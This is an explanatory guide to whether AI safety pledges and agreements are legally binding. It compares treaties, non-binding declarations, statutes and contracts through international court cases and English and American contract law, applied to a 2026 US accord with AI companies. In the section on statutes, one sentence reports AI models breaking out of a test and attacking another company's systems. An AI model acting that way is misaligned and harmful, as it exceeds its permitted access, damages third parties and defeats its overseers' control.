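# How to tell binding obligations from statements of intent in AI safety agreements and commitments

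## What it means for a promise to bind

Governments make promises about AI safety in treaties and declarations, and AI companies make them in safety policies, public pledges and terms of use for their customers. Some of these promises create legal duties, while others state goals that whoever made them can abandon without breaking any law. Readers often cannot tell the two kinds apart from a quick look at the wording, and public discussion of the promises can mislead them further.

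On September 29, 2026, US President Donald Trump and executives of six AI companies signed a short accord on internal controls and outside audits for advanced AI models. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and called it "almost like a constitution" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The text contains no penalty for a company that ignores it. Safety advocates responded that "morally binding" is not the same as enforceable (The News International, 2026, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*).

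In legal usage, calling a promise "morally binding" usually implies that it is not legally binding. In 1959 Gerald Fitzmaurice was drafting rules on treaties for the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts that drafts and clarifies international law. He distinguished a treaty from an "arrangement", which involves "at most moral obligations". This history comes from Forteau (2024), *First report on non-legally binding international agreements*, written for the same Commission. Diplomats use "politically binding" in a similar way. A 1997 proposal that the Commission study such texts suggested the title "Politically (not legally) binding acts".

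Someone who breaks a promise that binds only morally therefore faces criticism and a loss of trust, but the promise alone gives a court nothing to enforce. Trump's remark does not settle the accord's status, because he was one of seven signatories, speaking to reporters, and a court would give more weight to the text and to what all the signatories meant. Still, the remark would make it harder to argue that they meant to create legal duties.

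### Binding and enforceable

A promise is binding when it creates a legal duty, so that failing to perform it is a breach of law. A promise is enforceable when someone has the right to complain about a failure, some body can hear the complaint, and a consequence can follow. The two usually go together, so people use the words interchangeably. The French word for binding, *contraignant*, adds to the confusion because, as Forteau points out, it literally suggests coercion, though lawyers use it to mean obligation.

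The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that a treaty can be legally binding without being reliably enforceable. Each member state "undertakes never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and nobody seriously disputes that this is a legal duty. But the convention has no court and no inspectors of its own. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, and neither the United States nor Russia has given it general consent. A government can complain to the UN Security Council, but each of the five permanent members holds a veto. The Soviet Union, one of those five, joined the convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the breach in 1992, but no court ever ruled on it.

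The duty still had value because it made the programme unlawful, which let other governments demand its end as a matter of right. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on steps that included visits to biological sites. But the other governments had no judge to turn to. When no body can enforce a binding promise, the injured side has to rely on diplomacy, publicity and its own countermeasures, and how well those work depends a lot on who the injured side is.

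A company may also face a penalty over a safety pledge that is not a binding agreement, if the pledge deceived its customers. The legal duty then comes from a statute against deception, and the pledge is evidence of the deception.

(International lawyers use "binding" slightly more widely than this. As Forteau explains, a treaty can also end an existing obligation or fix the meaning of an earlier text, and such provisions bind the parties too. For a promise about AI safety the practical question is nearly always whether there is a duty.)

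### The document and the clause

Lawyers call the document as a whole an instrument, whether it is a treaty, contract, declaration or company policy. Whether the instrument has legal force is a separate question from whether a given sentence in it imposes a duty. People who read only the title tend to answer one question and assume they have answered both.

A treaty needs at least one binding provision to count as a treaty, Forteau writes, but the rest may be encouragement. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change contains both kinds of provision. Under Article 4, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive national climate plans. Under Article 7, parties "should strengthen their cooperation" on adapting to a warmer climate. A government that never submits a plan breaks international law, but if it neglects cooperation on adaptation, that sentence of Article 7 gives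 other parties no legal claim against it. A provision that encourages or states a goal without imposing a duty is called a hortatory clause.

Firm wording does not make a document legally binding. In September 2023 African heads of state issued the Nairobi Declaration on climate change, in which several consecutive paragraphs open with "we commit to". Taken alone, that phrase sounds stronger than much of the Paris Agreement. Yet Forteau cites the declaration as an example of states making a commitment, "albeit a non-legally binding one".

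Many AI safety documents are pledges written in the language of obligation. The signatories of the September 2026 accord, for example, "committed" to its measures. An agreement creates a legal duty only if the instrument is binding and the clause is firm, so a reader has to check both.

### The parts of a document

Treaties and formal contracts have much the same structure, and declarations and company policies often follow it. The table lists the parts in their usual order. Shorter documents leave some out.

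| Part | What it usually contains | What a careful reader looks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | The name of the instrument | A hint, and no more than that |
| Preamble or recitals | Reasons, background and aims | The problem the drafters had in mind |
| Operative clauses | Definitions, duties and exceptions | Who must do what, and by when |
| Final clauses | Starting date, amendment, withdrawal, disputes | A court or arbitrator; a statement that the text is not legally binding |
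| Signatures | Names and offices of the signatories | Whom each person signed for, and whether another step must follow |
| Annexes | Technical detail, lists, side declarations | Whether the main text makes them part of the instrument |

The opening of a treaty or constitution is usually called the preamble, and that of a contract or an EU law the recitals. Drafters normally put duties in the operative clauses. A non-binding clause, which contract lawyers also call an honour clause, states that the instrument creates no legal obligations. Drafters often place it near the end, so a reader who stops after the promises may miss it.

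A document's title is an especially unreliable guide to whether it is binding. According to Forteau, Argentina reminded other governments in a 2022 UN debate that several treaties use the word "arrangements" for binding instruments. The September accord has been reported under two names. Mascellino calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Neither "accord" nor "joint commitment" is a legal category that would settle whether it is binding.

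Signatures can also be misleading, because they do not always bind a state. Many treaties bind a state only once it ratifies them, meaning that it formally confirms its consent, usually after a vote at home. At the end of a treaty conference, delegates may sign a "final act" that records what the meeting did. Lawyers generally regard final acts as non-binding, as Forteau notes, although in rare cases one contains a binding commitment.

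### Where legal force comes from

A promise is legally binding when a body of law makes it so, and three bodies of law matter most for AI safety promises.

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, whose parties intend to create rights and duties under international law, whatever they call the document. A company cannot make a treaty. The Commission's current project on non-binding agreements also excludes private entities. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, reports that the project's drafting committee dropped the phrase "other entities" because readers might have thought it included them.

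Contract law covers agreements between private parties, and between a private party and a government, such as when a ministry buys access to an AI model. A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. Typically, each side gives something in return for what it gets. Contract law is national, so the requirements differ between countries.

Statutes bind companies without their agreement. Consumer protection law penalises companies that deceive customers, and securities law penalises those that mislead investors. Securities law has become more relevant to AI as developers prepare to sell shares to the public. Statutes on AI itself impose duties directly. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models, whereas the American approach is voluntary (Aletihad, 2026).

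The same measure can therefore be optional in one document and compulsory in another. Outside audits are central to the September accord, and The News International reported that California became the first state to pass a law on audit standards that same month. Other statutes apply to AI companies whether or not they have promised anything. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, a class action accused OpenAI of breaching California's computer fraud statute, according to Duball.

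A text may fall under more than one of these headings. The drafting committee defines a non-binding international agreement as a text that creates no rights or obligations "under international law". Fife explains that the committee added those words because such a text can still have binding effects under a participant's domestic law. Treaty law does not apply to the September accord because its signatories include companies, so any legal force would have to come from contract or statute.

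### Soft law, and why people choose it

Soft law is a loose term for texts that set standards of behaviour without creating legal duties. These include declarations, codes of conduct, guidelines and many resolutions of international bodies. Soft law is broader than non-binding agreements because it includes texts that nobody agreed to as a bargain, such as a UN agency's guidelines. Poland warned the Commission in 2022 against treating the two as one topic.

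A non-binding text can still have legal effect. In 2018 the International Law Commission concluded that an agreement among a treaty's parties about what the treaty means can count in interpreting it, even if the agreement is not binding. Forteau, then a member, had opposed this, arguing that interpreters should regard such an agreement among all the parties as binding. France's highest administrative court held in 2020 that people can challenge official recommendations and guidelines that are likely to significantly affect their rights or situation.

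Some scholars would exclude everything non-binding from law. Others, associated with the Dutch scholar Jan Klabbers, would call any written mutual commitment between states a treaty, so that governments could not promise things in writing and disclaim them afterwards. Forteau grants that such rigid rules are simple but finds them of limited use to officials who face a document in the grey area between binding and non-binding, and these documents are common. Klabbers's position appeals to anyone who worries about empty pledges, but governments that did not want to be bound would probably just write less down.

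Chile made nearly the same argument at the conference that adopted the treaty rules in 1969. Its delegate warned that if the law did not clearly distinguish political texts from treaties, states "might hesitate to take a definite stand in writing" on their shared political views.

Speed is the most common reason for choosing a non-binding text. Each country usually has to ratify a treaty, and in the United States a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. A declaration can take effect the day ministers approve it. It is also easier to revise, which matters when the technology changes between summits, because changes to a treaty commonly have to be ratified too. In a summary for the Council of Europe, Forteau stressed that the Commission's work should not reduce the flexibility that international negotiations require.

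Non-binding agreements are also open to participants who could not sign a treaty, including companies. Ministries and cities often conclude them. Fife gives the example of sister-city agreements, whose signatories do not always have authority to make binding commitments for their state. Voluntary agreements are also sometimes used where legislators have not acted. Duball describes the September accord as a stopgap while Congress remains at an impasse, and Mascellino reports that its wording leaves open a later move into law or regulation.

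When a promise isn't binding, the people it is supposed to protect lose out. Klabbers worries that memorandums of understanding, which governments often use for non-binding agreements, may give those people no legal protection. Ee and O'Brien raised a similar doubt early on about AI pledges, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. They thought the voluntary safety commitments that seven American companies made to the White House in July 2023 were significant, but found it unclear how much force they would have without legislation behind them.

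### The order of the questions

It is best to establish what kind of instrument a document is before interpreting its clauses, because a firmly worded clause means little without that context.

1. What kind of instrument is it? For an agreement between governments, the test is whether it is a treaty. For a company's promise, the test is whether it is part of a contract.
2. Where in the document does the promise stand? Words in a preamble or recital do a different job from words in an operative clause.
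3. Does the clause impose a duty? That depends on who must act, how definite the action is, and how much room the wording leaves to the person who promised.
4. Can someone enforce the promise by another route, such as a statute on consumer protection, securities or AI?

If the answer to the first question is no, the reader can skip to the fourth, because a text that is neither a treaty nor a contract may still have legal consequences. A promise then falls into one of four categories: binding and enforceable; binding but hard to enforce, like the ban on biological weapons; not binding as an agreement but open to legal action on other grounds; or a statement of intent.

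## Step one for governments: is the agreement a treaty?

A written agreement between governments creates duties under international law only if it is a treaty. The standard definition is in Article 2(1)(a) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets most of the rules for making and interpreting treaties. It defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". A treaty can consist of one document or several, and its title makes no difference.

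The same definition applies to states that never joined the Convention, because it is also customary law, which arises from the general practice of states. In 2017, the International Court of Justice applied the definition to Somalia and Kenya, neither of which was a party.

The hard part of the definition is "governed by international law", which implicitly requires an intention to be legally bound. The International Law Commission, which wrote the first draft of the Convention, used the same phrase in its 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* and explained in its commentary that the phrase covered intention. The International Court of Justice (2025) has since stated that without an intention to be legally bound, "it is not possible to qualify an instrument as a treaty".

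Lawyers infer whether states intended to be bound from evidence, not from what a minister privately had in mind. The Institut de Droit International (1983), an association of international lawyers, listed the evidence that counts: the terms of the text, the circumstances in which states adopted it, and how they behaved afterwards.

### The text and the circumstances

In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels to discuss several disputes, including who owned the continental shelf under the Aegean Sea. They issued a joint communiqué, which nobody signed or initialled, saying they had "decided" that the shelf question should be resolved "by the International Court at The Hague" (*Separate Opinion of Judge Tarazi*). Greece went to the Court alone in August 1976, relying partly on that statement. Turkey did not appear, but it wrote to the Court that the communiqué was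 not an agreement in law.

The International Court of Justice (1978) knew of no rule that prevented a communiqué from being binding, and said that a judge must look "above all" at the actual terms and the particular circumstances. Greece lost because of the circumstances. Before the Brussels meeting, Turkish officials had talked about going to the Court jointly, after the two countries had negotiated a special agreement (a treaty that refers a dispute to a court), and nothing in the communiqué showed that Turkey had dropped that condition. By 12 votes to 2, the judges found that they had no jurisdiction. They did not need to decide whether the communiqué had some weaker legal force, such as a duty to negotiate, and *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025) notes that they took care to preserve its role.

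The case diplomats have most reason to remember is between Qatar and Bahrain, which disputed some islands and a sea boundary. Saudi Arabia had been mediating for years when the three foreign ministers signed a short document at a Gulf summit in Doha in December 1990. It was headed "Minutes" and opened with the words "The following was agreed". The ministers reaffirmed earlier commitments, gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a solution, and agreed that the parties could then take the matter to the International Court of Justice. Qatar did so in July 1991.

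Bahrain objected that the minutes only recorded a conversation. Its foreign minister told the Court in a written statement that he had been willing to sign "a statement recording a political understanding" but never a binding agreement. He added that, under Bahrain's constitution, he could not have signed a territorial treaty that took effect immediately. Bahrain also pointed out that Qatar had waited six months before registering the minutes with the United Nations.

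In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice rejected Bahrain's arguments and held that the signed minutes were a binding agreement. The minutes did more than summarise a discussion, because "they enumerate the commitments to which the Parties have consented". The Court found it unnecessary to ask what either minister had intended. Having signed such a text, the Bahraini minister could not later say that he had meant something less than a binding agreement. Late registration did not affect the agreement's validity, nor did any disregard of Qatar's own constitutional procedures. The vote was 15 to 1, though one judge in the majority, Nicolas Valticos, agreed "less readily" about the minutes, which he thought the ministers had signed in obscure conditions and ambiguous terms.

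A government that wants a text to remain political rather than become a treaty has to show that in the text or in the dealings around it. A minister's explanation after a dispute has begun carries almost no weight.

Calling an agreement a "memorandum of understanding" does little to keep it from being a binding treaty. In April 2009 a Kenyan and a Somali minister signed a memorandum under which neither country would object when the other submitted its continental shelf claims to a UN scientific commission. Somalia's parliament later rejected it. When Somalia sued Kenya over their sea boundary, Kenya argued that the case did not belong in court because the memorandum was a treaty committing both sides to settle the boundary by negotiation. Somalia replied that it was not bound because it had never ratified the memorandum.

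Finding that a text is a treaty does not settle what, if anything, a given clause requires. In *Maritime Delimitation in the Indian Ocean* (2017), the International Court of Justice held that a memorandum between Somalia and Kenya was a binding treaty. The ministers had signed with their governments' authority, and the text was to enter into force on signature, so ratification was unnecessary. Kenya had also registered it with the United Nations, and Somalia had not protested for almost five years. But the Court found that the memorandum did not prescribe how the two states had to settle their boundary dispute, and it rejected Kenya's objection to the Court's jurisdiction.

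### What the signatories do afterwards

The 2002 Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea looked more like a treaty than the Doha minutes did. The foreign ministers of China and the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed it. It has a preamble and refers to "the Parties", and in it the parties "undertake" to resolve their disputes peacefully through negotiation. When the Philippines began an arbitration against China in 2013, China refused to take part but published a paper arguing that the declaration bound both countries to negotiate and ruled out arbitration.

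In October 2015 the tribunal rejected that argument. It accepted that the declaration had some features of a treaty, but much of the text restated duties the states already had, and other provisions only said what they "may" do. The history also counted against China. The governments had tried to agree on a binding code of conduct, settled for the declaration as a step towards one, and kept negotiating the code after 2002. In 2000 a Chinese spokesperson had described the planned text as a political document. The tribunal concluded that the declaration was an aspirational political text, and the arbitration went ahead.

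Later conduct was decisive in the most recent of these cases at the International Court of Justice. Gabon and Equatorial Guinea both claimed three small islands and the waters around them. Gabon relied on a "Convention" that it said the two presidents had signed in Bata in September 1974. Nobody could produce an original, and Gabon had first shown Equatorial Guinea a photocopy in 2003. The judges assumed, without deciding, that the presidents had signed the text.

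The document looked like a treaty, with a preamble, ten articles and a provision on entry into force. In it, one state "cedes" land to the other and the two "recognize" each other's islands, and the International Court of Justice thought these verbs indicated legal obligation. Equatorial Guinea argued that the document was at most an agreement to keep negotiating. Article 7 still required the two governments to draw up protocols fixing the exact limits of the ceded land, and in a note at the end the presidents agreed to rewrite the article on the sea boundary. The circumstances of the signing did not help either side, since no minutes or drafts survived and the diplomatic correspondence gave some support to each.

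The remaining evidence was how the two governments had behaved over nearly thirty years. They never drew up the protocols. They negotiated over the same islands and boundaries between 1979 and 2003, and at recorded meetings in 1985, 1993 and 2001 neither mentioned the convention. Gabon did not mention it even when protesting against an exploration permit in 1990 and a boundary decree in 1999. Gabon told the Court that it had kept silent for the sake of good relations and in keeping with African traditions of settling disputes. The judges found no evidence for this, and Gabon could not explain why it had felt free to speak only in 2003. They held that the convention was not a treaty with the force of law.

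The Court also said more generally that the weight of each indication depends on the case, that several indications pointing the same way can be more decisive than any one alone, and that clear conduct by both sides over a long period may count for more than conduct by one side. This last point reconciles the judgment with the one on Qatar, where a single state's six-month delay proved nothing.

(For AI agreements this kind of evidence is thin, because the texts are only a few years old. A reader today has to rely mostly on the words and on what governments said when they adopted them.)

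The legal status of dealings between two governments can change quickly, as a dispute between Rwanda and the United Kingdom shows. In April 2022 they signed a memorandum, expressly not binding in international law, under which Rwanda would receive asylum seekers from Britain. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that removals under it were unlawful, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Dissenting and Separate Opinion* recounts, and weeks later the two governments signed a treaty. They then fixed the payments in an exchange of diplomatic notes. The British government elected in 2024 wanted to end the scheme, and that November it asked Rwanda by diplomatic note to forgo two payments of £50 million. Rwanda replied that the proposed arrangements were "acceptable". In February 2025, after Britain announced measures against Rwanda over the conflict in eastern Congo, Rwanda declared that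 it no longer accepted them, and it later claimed the money.

In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2026), a tribunal of three arbitrators ruled against Rwanda. The arbitrators found the two notes alone unclear on whether the governments meant to amend the treaty terms, because Rwanda's reply did not address the exchange's legal effect. A majority therefore looked at how the notes had come about. In its own record of a call between ministers, Rwanda had written that the draft note, once approved, "would be legally binding for both parties". Rwandan officials had also proposed wording under which Britain would make no further payments to the fund in question. The majority concluded that Rwanda had agreed to give up the £100 million. As in the Doha case, an apparently modest diplomatic paper had legal force, but here the evidence came more from emails and call notes than from the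 text.

### Should intention matter at all?

Jan Klabbers thinks that lawyers give too much weight to intention. He would treat any written mutual commitment between states as a treaty, so that governments cannot disclaim it later. In *The Concept of Treaty in International Law* (1996), he argued that "politically binding" is not a real alternative, because a promise is an attempt to bind and international law governs promises between states. The Doha minutes are his best example, since the Court enforced the written commitments and declined to ask what the ministers had intended.

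Anthony Aust, for many years a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, argued in *Modern Treaty Law and Practice* that governments conclude many memorandums they do not regard as treaties, and word them carefully to show this. Using memorandums saves time and lets governments keep some texts confidential. Calling all of these texts treaties would mean telling both sides that they had done something neither wanted. Duncan Hollis, an American treaty scholar, reaches a similar result by treating treaties, contracts and political commitments as kinds of agreement, distinguished by which system of rules, if any, the participants chose. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and cooperation in Europe, is an older example of a nonbinding agreement. Oscar Schachter's article *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* reports that American and other Western delegates stated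 during the conference that it was not a legal commitment, and Schachter found no sign that other signatories disagreed.

Whether Klabbers is right depends on what intention means. If it means a state of mind, he is right that courts largely ignore it and that they should. If it means what the text and the surrounding dealings would convey to the other side, the Doha judgment still applies the test. The later cases support the second meaning. Klabbers could explain the Bata convention as an unfinished draft, but the South China Sea declaration was a finished text full of mutual undertakings, and the tribunal still held that it was not binding. His worry about evasion is still a good one, and it has come up again in the International Law Commission.

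### The Commission's draft conclusions of 2026

The Commission is preparing "draft conclusions" to help officials tell treaties from non-binding agreements. The conclusions will not be law, but courts and foreign ministries often rely on the Commission's work. In 2026 it provisionally adopted the first five, and the fourth and fifth set out the test.

Under draft conclusion 4, whether an agreement is binding depends on the participants' intention. An official first looks for an express statement of whether they mean to be legally bound. If there is none, the official turns to other elements, assessed "as a whole" and case by case. Without a common intention to be bound, the agreement is not binding. Fife, who chaired the drafting committee, explained that its members wrote that intention "can" be established in this way partly because the attempt might not always succeed.

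Under draft conclusion 5, a clause saying that an agreement is not binding is "normally sufficient" to identify the participants' intention. Forteau, who leads the project, had first proposed that an express statement by all the parties that a text is or is not binding should be sufficient. After comments from governments and other members, the committee weakened the effect of such statements and limited the rule to those saying a text is *not* binding. Problems typically arise when an agreement contradicts itself, for instance by including both a non-binding clause and a procedure for settling disputes.

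The Commission's members disagreed about whether a non-binding clause should create a presumption that the text is not a treaty, which a state claiming otherwise would have to rebut. Those in favour pointed out that such clauses are common in diplomatic practice. Opponents thought a presumption would conflict with the rule that all the elements count together. Some also feared that it would let governments write a text full of firm obligations and cancel them in one line, which is close to Klabbers's complaint. Santalova (2026), in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, adds that members had in mind how often people without legal training draft these agreements. The Commission's commentary is to explain that the clause creates no automatic presumption and how much weight it carries. Members also noted that a text is not binding just because it lacks such a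 clause.

The practical difference is probably small, because a judge who starts from "normally sufficient" will nearly always reach the same result as one who applies a presumption. It would matter when the evidence is evenly balanced, since a presumption would then decide the case.

There is still no list of elements for deciding whether a text is a treaty when it doesn't expressly say whether it is binding. Forteau will propose one in 2027, and Santalova expects it to be indicative and open-ended. Several members, including Fife, warned against relying too heavily on the Gabon judgment, because the question there was whether the Bata document was a treaty or a draft of one. The treatment of texts that mix binding and non-binding provisions is also unsettled. Two codes of conduct on maritime security, the Yaoundé code and the Jeddah amendment to the Djibouti code, are expressly non-binding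 except for one provision each. Forteau wrote in his third report that a single binding provision makes the whole agreement a treaty, but after members raised these examples he promised to address such exceptions in the commentary.

### Drafting signals in British and American guidance

For now, the most useful guidance on wording comes from governments. The British Foreign Office publishes guidance on treaties and memorandums of understanding, and the US State Department publishes guidance on non-binding documents. Both list words that officials should avoid if they do not want to create a treaty, so a reader can treat those words as signs that an agreement may be one.

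| Feature | Usual in a treaty | Usual in a non-binding text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those taking part | "Parties" | "Participants", or the governments by name |
| Verbs | "shall", "agree", "undertake" | "will", "intend to", "should" |
| Start | "enters into force" | "comes into effect" |
| Divisions | Articles | Paragraphs or sections |
| Registration | Registered with the United Nations | Not registered; sometimes a statement that the text is not eligible |
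| Disputes | A court or arbitrator may decide | Consultation between the participants only |

A clause that lets one side take the other to a court or arbitrator is strong evidence of a treaty, because there is little reason to have a judge rule on promises that have no legal force. Rwanda could bring its claim because Article 22 of the 2023 treaty provided for arbitration. A provision on entry into force is also evidence. The International Court of Justice relied on one in the Somali case and treated one as indicative in the Gabonese case.

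Registration with the UN does not prove that a text is a treaty. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires states to register their treaties, and a state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN body. But officials in the UN Secretariat do not examine whether a text is a treaty. When Equatorial Guinea protested in 2004 against the registration of the Bata convention, they replied that registration does not give a document the status of a treaty "if it does not already possess that status". Prompt registration is still some evidence of what one government believed at the time, but registering the Bata convention 29 years late did not help Gabon.

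The word "will" is the least reliable signal of whether an agreement is binding. British officials use it as the standard non-binding replacement for "shall", while American guidance prefers phrases such as "intend to" and "should". Fife's committee noted that states can attach different meanings to the same term, and the British and American governments have disagreed over whether some of their defence memorandums were binding. Classification under American regulations therefore depends on more than vocabulary, including whether the parties intended to be legally bound, how significant the arrangement is, and whether its terms are specific enough for anyone to judge compliance. The State Department also warns its officials that calling a document a memorandum of understanding does not make it non-binding.

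Britain's dealings with Rwanda show that wording typical of non-binding texts can appear in a binding agreement. In April 2022 the British note on payments under the non-binding memorandum proposed that the exchange "will place on record the understanding of our two Governments" and "come into effect" on the date of the reply. The note of November 2024 used the same formula. British guidance recommends this vocabulary for non-binding texts, but when Rwanda took the dispute to arbitration, Britain argued that the 2024 exchange was legally binding, and won.

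### When one state's public statement binds it

A state can also bind itself without any agreement. The leading case is *Nuclear Tests*, which Australia and New Zealand brought against France in 1973 over its atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. In 1974 the French president and his ministers said in several public statements that the atmospheric tests that year would be the last. The International Court of Justice held that these statements bound France. A public declaration creates a legal duty if the state making it intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts it or gives anything in return. The Court based this rule on good faith, because other states may rely on such a declaration and are entitled to have it respected.

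The judges voted 9 to 6 to dismiss the case, concluding that the dispute had disappeared. The ruling was contentious, partly because France had not appeared and had never said that it regarded its statements as legally binding. The Court itself said that statements limiting a state's freedom of action should be read restrictively. This mattered in 1995, when France announced a new series of underground tests and New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case. The Court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

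A chamber of the Court was more cautious in 1986, in a frontier dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. In 1975 the Malian president had told a news agency that his government would comply with the decision of an African mediation commission even if it drew the frontier through Bamako, Mali's capital. Burkina Faso argued that this statement bound Mali. The chamber disagreed, for a reason that limits the rule. France had been addressing the whole world and had no other practical way to make its promise, whereas Mali and Burkina Faso could have signed an agreement if they had wanted a binding commitment. Because they had not, the chamber found no ground to treat the president's statement as one.

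In 2006 the International Law Commission collected the rules on when a declaration binds a state in ten guiding principles. A declaration, oral or written, can bind a state if it is public and shows a will to be bound. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can always make one, while other officials can do so only in their own areas. Its effect depends on its content, the circumstances and the reactions of other states. The terms must be "clear and specific", and in case of doubt a judge reads them narrowly. The state cannot withdraw a binding declaration arbitrarily, and whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends partly on how far others have relied on the declaration.

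Most government announcements about AI do not meet this standard. A minister's promise to develop the technology responsibly is too vague to bind anyone. A president's declaration to the world that the country would never let an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon would come much closer, but whether it was binding would depend on whether the president meant to accept a legal duty or to announce a policy.

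## Step one for companies: is the promise a contract?

A state can bind itself by a public declaration that nobody has accepted. A company generally cannot. Its published promise about AI safety creates a duty in private law only if the promise is part of a contract, or if someone relied on it in a way that courts protect. Either way there has to be another person to whom the company made the promise. (English law also lets a company bind itself by deed, a formal document that needs nothing in return, but safety policies do not normally take that form.)

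English courts look for five elements in a contract. The table lists each one and what a company would have to do for a published pledge to meet it.

| Element | Meaning | How a published pledge could meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer | A promise to be bound on stated terms if someone accepts | The company asks readers to do something specific |
| Acceptance | Agreement to the offer, in words or by doing what it asks | A reader does it, knowing of the pledge |
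| Consideration | Something given in exchange for the promise | The act costs the reader effort or money, or benefits the company |
| Certainty | Terms clear enough for a judge to tell whether the promisor kept them | The company names a measure, a date or a sum |
| Intention to create legal relations | Outward signs that the promisor accepts legal consequences | The company shows that it is serious and does not call the pledge voluntary |

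American law requires much the same, except for the last element. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American case law, the parties need not have thought about legal consequences, although a stated intention not to be bound can prevent a contract from forming. In both countries, judges ask what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood, so a chief executive's private reservations don't count.

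### A promise to the whole world

In November 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a "£100 reward" for anyone who caught influenza after using its product three times a day for two weeks. The product was a rubber ball that puffed carbolic acid vapour into the nose. The company added that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank, "shewing our sincerity in the matter". Louisa Carlill bought a ball, used it as directed for about eight weeks and caught influenza. The company refused to pay.

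In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co*, the Court of Appeal made the company pay. The company argued that its advertisement was puffery, a statement too vague or promotional for a reasonable person to rely on. The judges pointed to the bank deposit as proof that the company was serious. The company also argued that nobody can contract with the whole world. Lord Justice Bowen answered that a person can make an offer to the whole world, and the contract is then with those who do what the offer asks. Carlill did not need to tell the company she accepted, because using the ball was her acceptance. It was also her consideration, because she had gone to some trouble at the company's request.

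The closest equivalent in AI is a bounty. If a company publicly offers $20,000 to anyone who can bypass its model's safety filters under stated rules, a researcher who does so has a claim very like Carlill's.

In a typical safety framework, a company describes the risks it tests for and what it will do at certain thresholds. It promises to test its models and perhaps to delay a release, but it does not ask the reader to do anything, so the reader has no offer to accept and gives nothing in exchange.

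A paying customer has a better argument because they have handed over money, but their contract is usually the terms of service, and the safety framework is a separate document. American judges faced a similar problem in 2004, after Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for a security study. Passengers sued, relying on the privacy policy on the airline's website. Federal judges in Minnesota and North Dakota dismissed their contract claims. They treated the policy as a general statement of how the company did business, and noted that the passengers had not alleged that they read it before buying tickets. Later courts have been more willing to enforce a privacy policy when the terms that users accept incorporate it. For a safety framework, too, the reader can check whether the customer agreed to anything that makes it part of the contract.

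Employees may be better placed than customers to show that a company's promise is a contract. In 1983 the Minnesota Supreme Court held in *Pine River State Bank v. Mettille* that an employer's handbook could be an offer, which staff accept by staying in their jobs. By that reasoning, a promise that staff can raise safety concerns without retaliation is closer to a contract than anything the company promises the public, unless the promise to staff carries a prominent disclaimer.

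The requirement that a contract's terms be certain is enough alone to rule out many pledges. In 1941 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to enforce the sale of a van because the buyer was to pay the balance "on hire-purchase terms". There were too many kinds of hire-purchase agreement for a judge to know which one the parties meant. A pledge to develop AI responsibly is even vaguer. A pledge to publish the results of a named test before each release would probably be certain enough, and wording such as "reasonable efforts" falls in between.

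### Honour clauses and comfort letters

Businesses that do not want a contract can write that they are not making one. In 1913 two English paper manufacturers made a written arrangement for Rose and Frank, a New York firm, to sell their paper in North America. The parties wrote that the arrangement was "not entered into, nor is this memorandum written, as a formal or legal agreement", and that they "honourably pledge themselves" to it. The manufacturers ended it in 1919 without the agreed notice, and Rose and Frank sued.

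In *Rose and Frank Co v JR Crompton and Bros*, the trial judge thought the arrangement was binding anyway, but the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords disagreed. English judges normally presume that businesses intend their agreements with each other to be legally binding, but this clause displaced the presumption. The clause therefore does more than its equivalent in an agreement between governments, which the International Law Commission calls only "normally sufficient" to identify what the participants intended.

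The House of Lords also held that the manufacturers had to fill the individual orders they had already accepted, because each order was an ordinary contract. An honour clause therefore does not necessarily cover later agreements made under the same arrangement. If an AI company signs a voluntary pledge to let a government institute test its models, and then signs a testing contract with that institute, the contract is binding even though the pledge is not.

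Many company promises are less firm than they look, even without an honour clause. The outcome of *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining* depended on the word "policy". In the 1980s the bank Kleinwort Benson agreed to lend up to £10 million to a subsidiary of Malaysia Mining that traded in tin. The parent refused to guarantee the loan and instead gave the bank a comfort letter, which is meant to reassure a lender without amounting to a guarantee. The bank charged a higher interest rate in return. The letter's key sentence said "It is our policy to ensure" that the subsidiary's business "is at all times in a position to meet its liabilities to you". In 1985 the tin market collapsed, the subsidiary failed, and the parent declined to pay.

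The trial judge found that the parent had made a contractual promise, because the bank had relied on the letter, both sides were commercial, and nothing in the letter disclaimed legal effect. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 1989, reading the sentence as a statement of present fact about the company's policy. Nobody suggested that the statement was false when the parent made it, and truthfully stating a policy is not a promise never to change it. Elsewhere in the letter, the parent had written that it "will not" reduce its shareholding in the subsidiary before repayment, so it evidently knew how to make a promise about the future.

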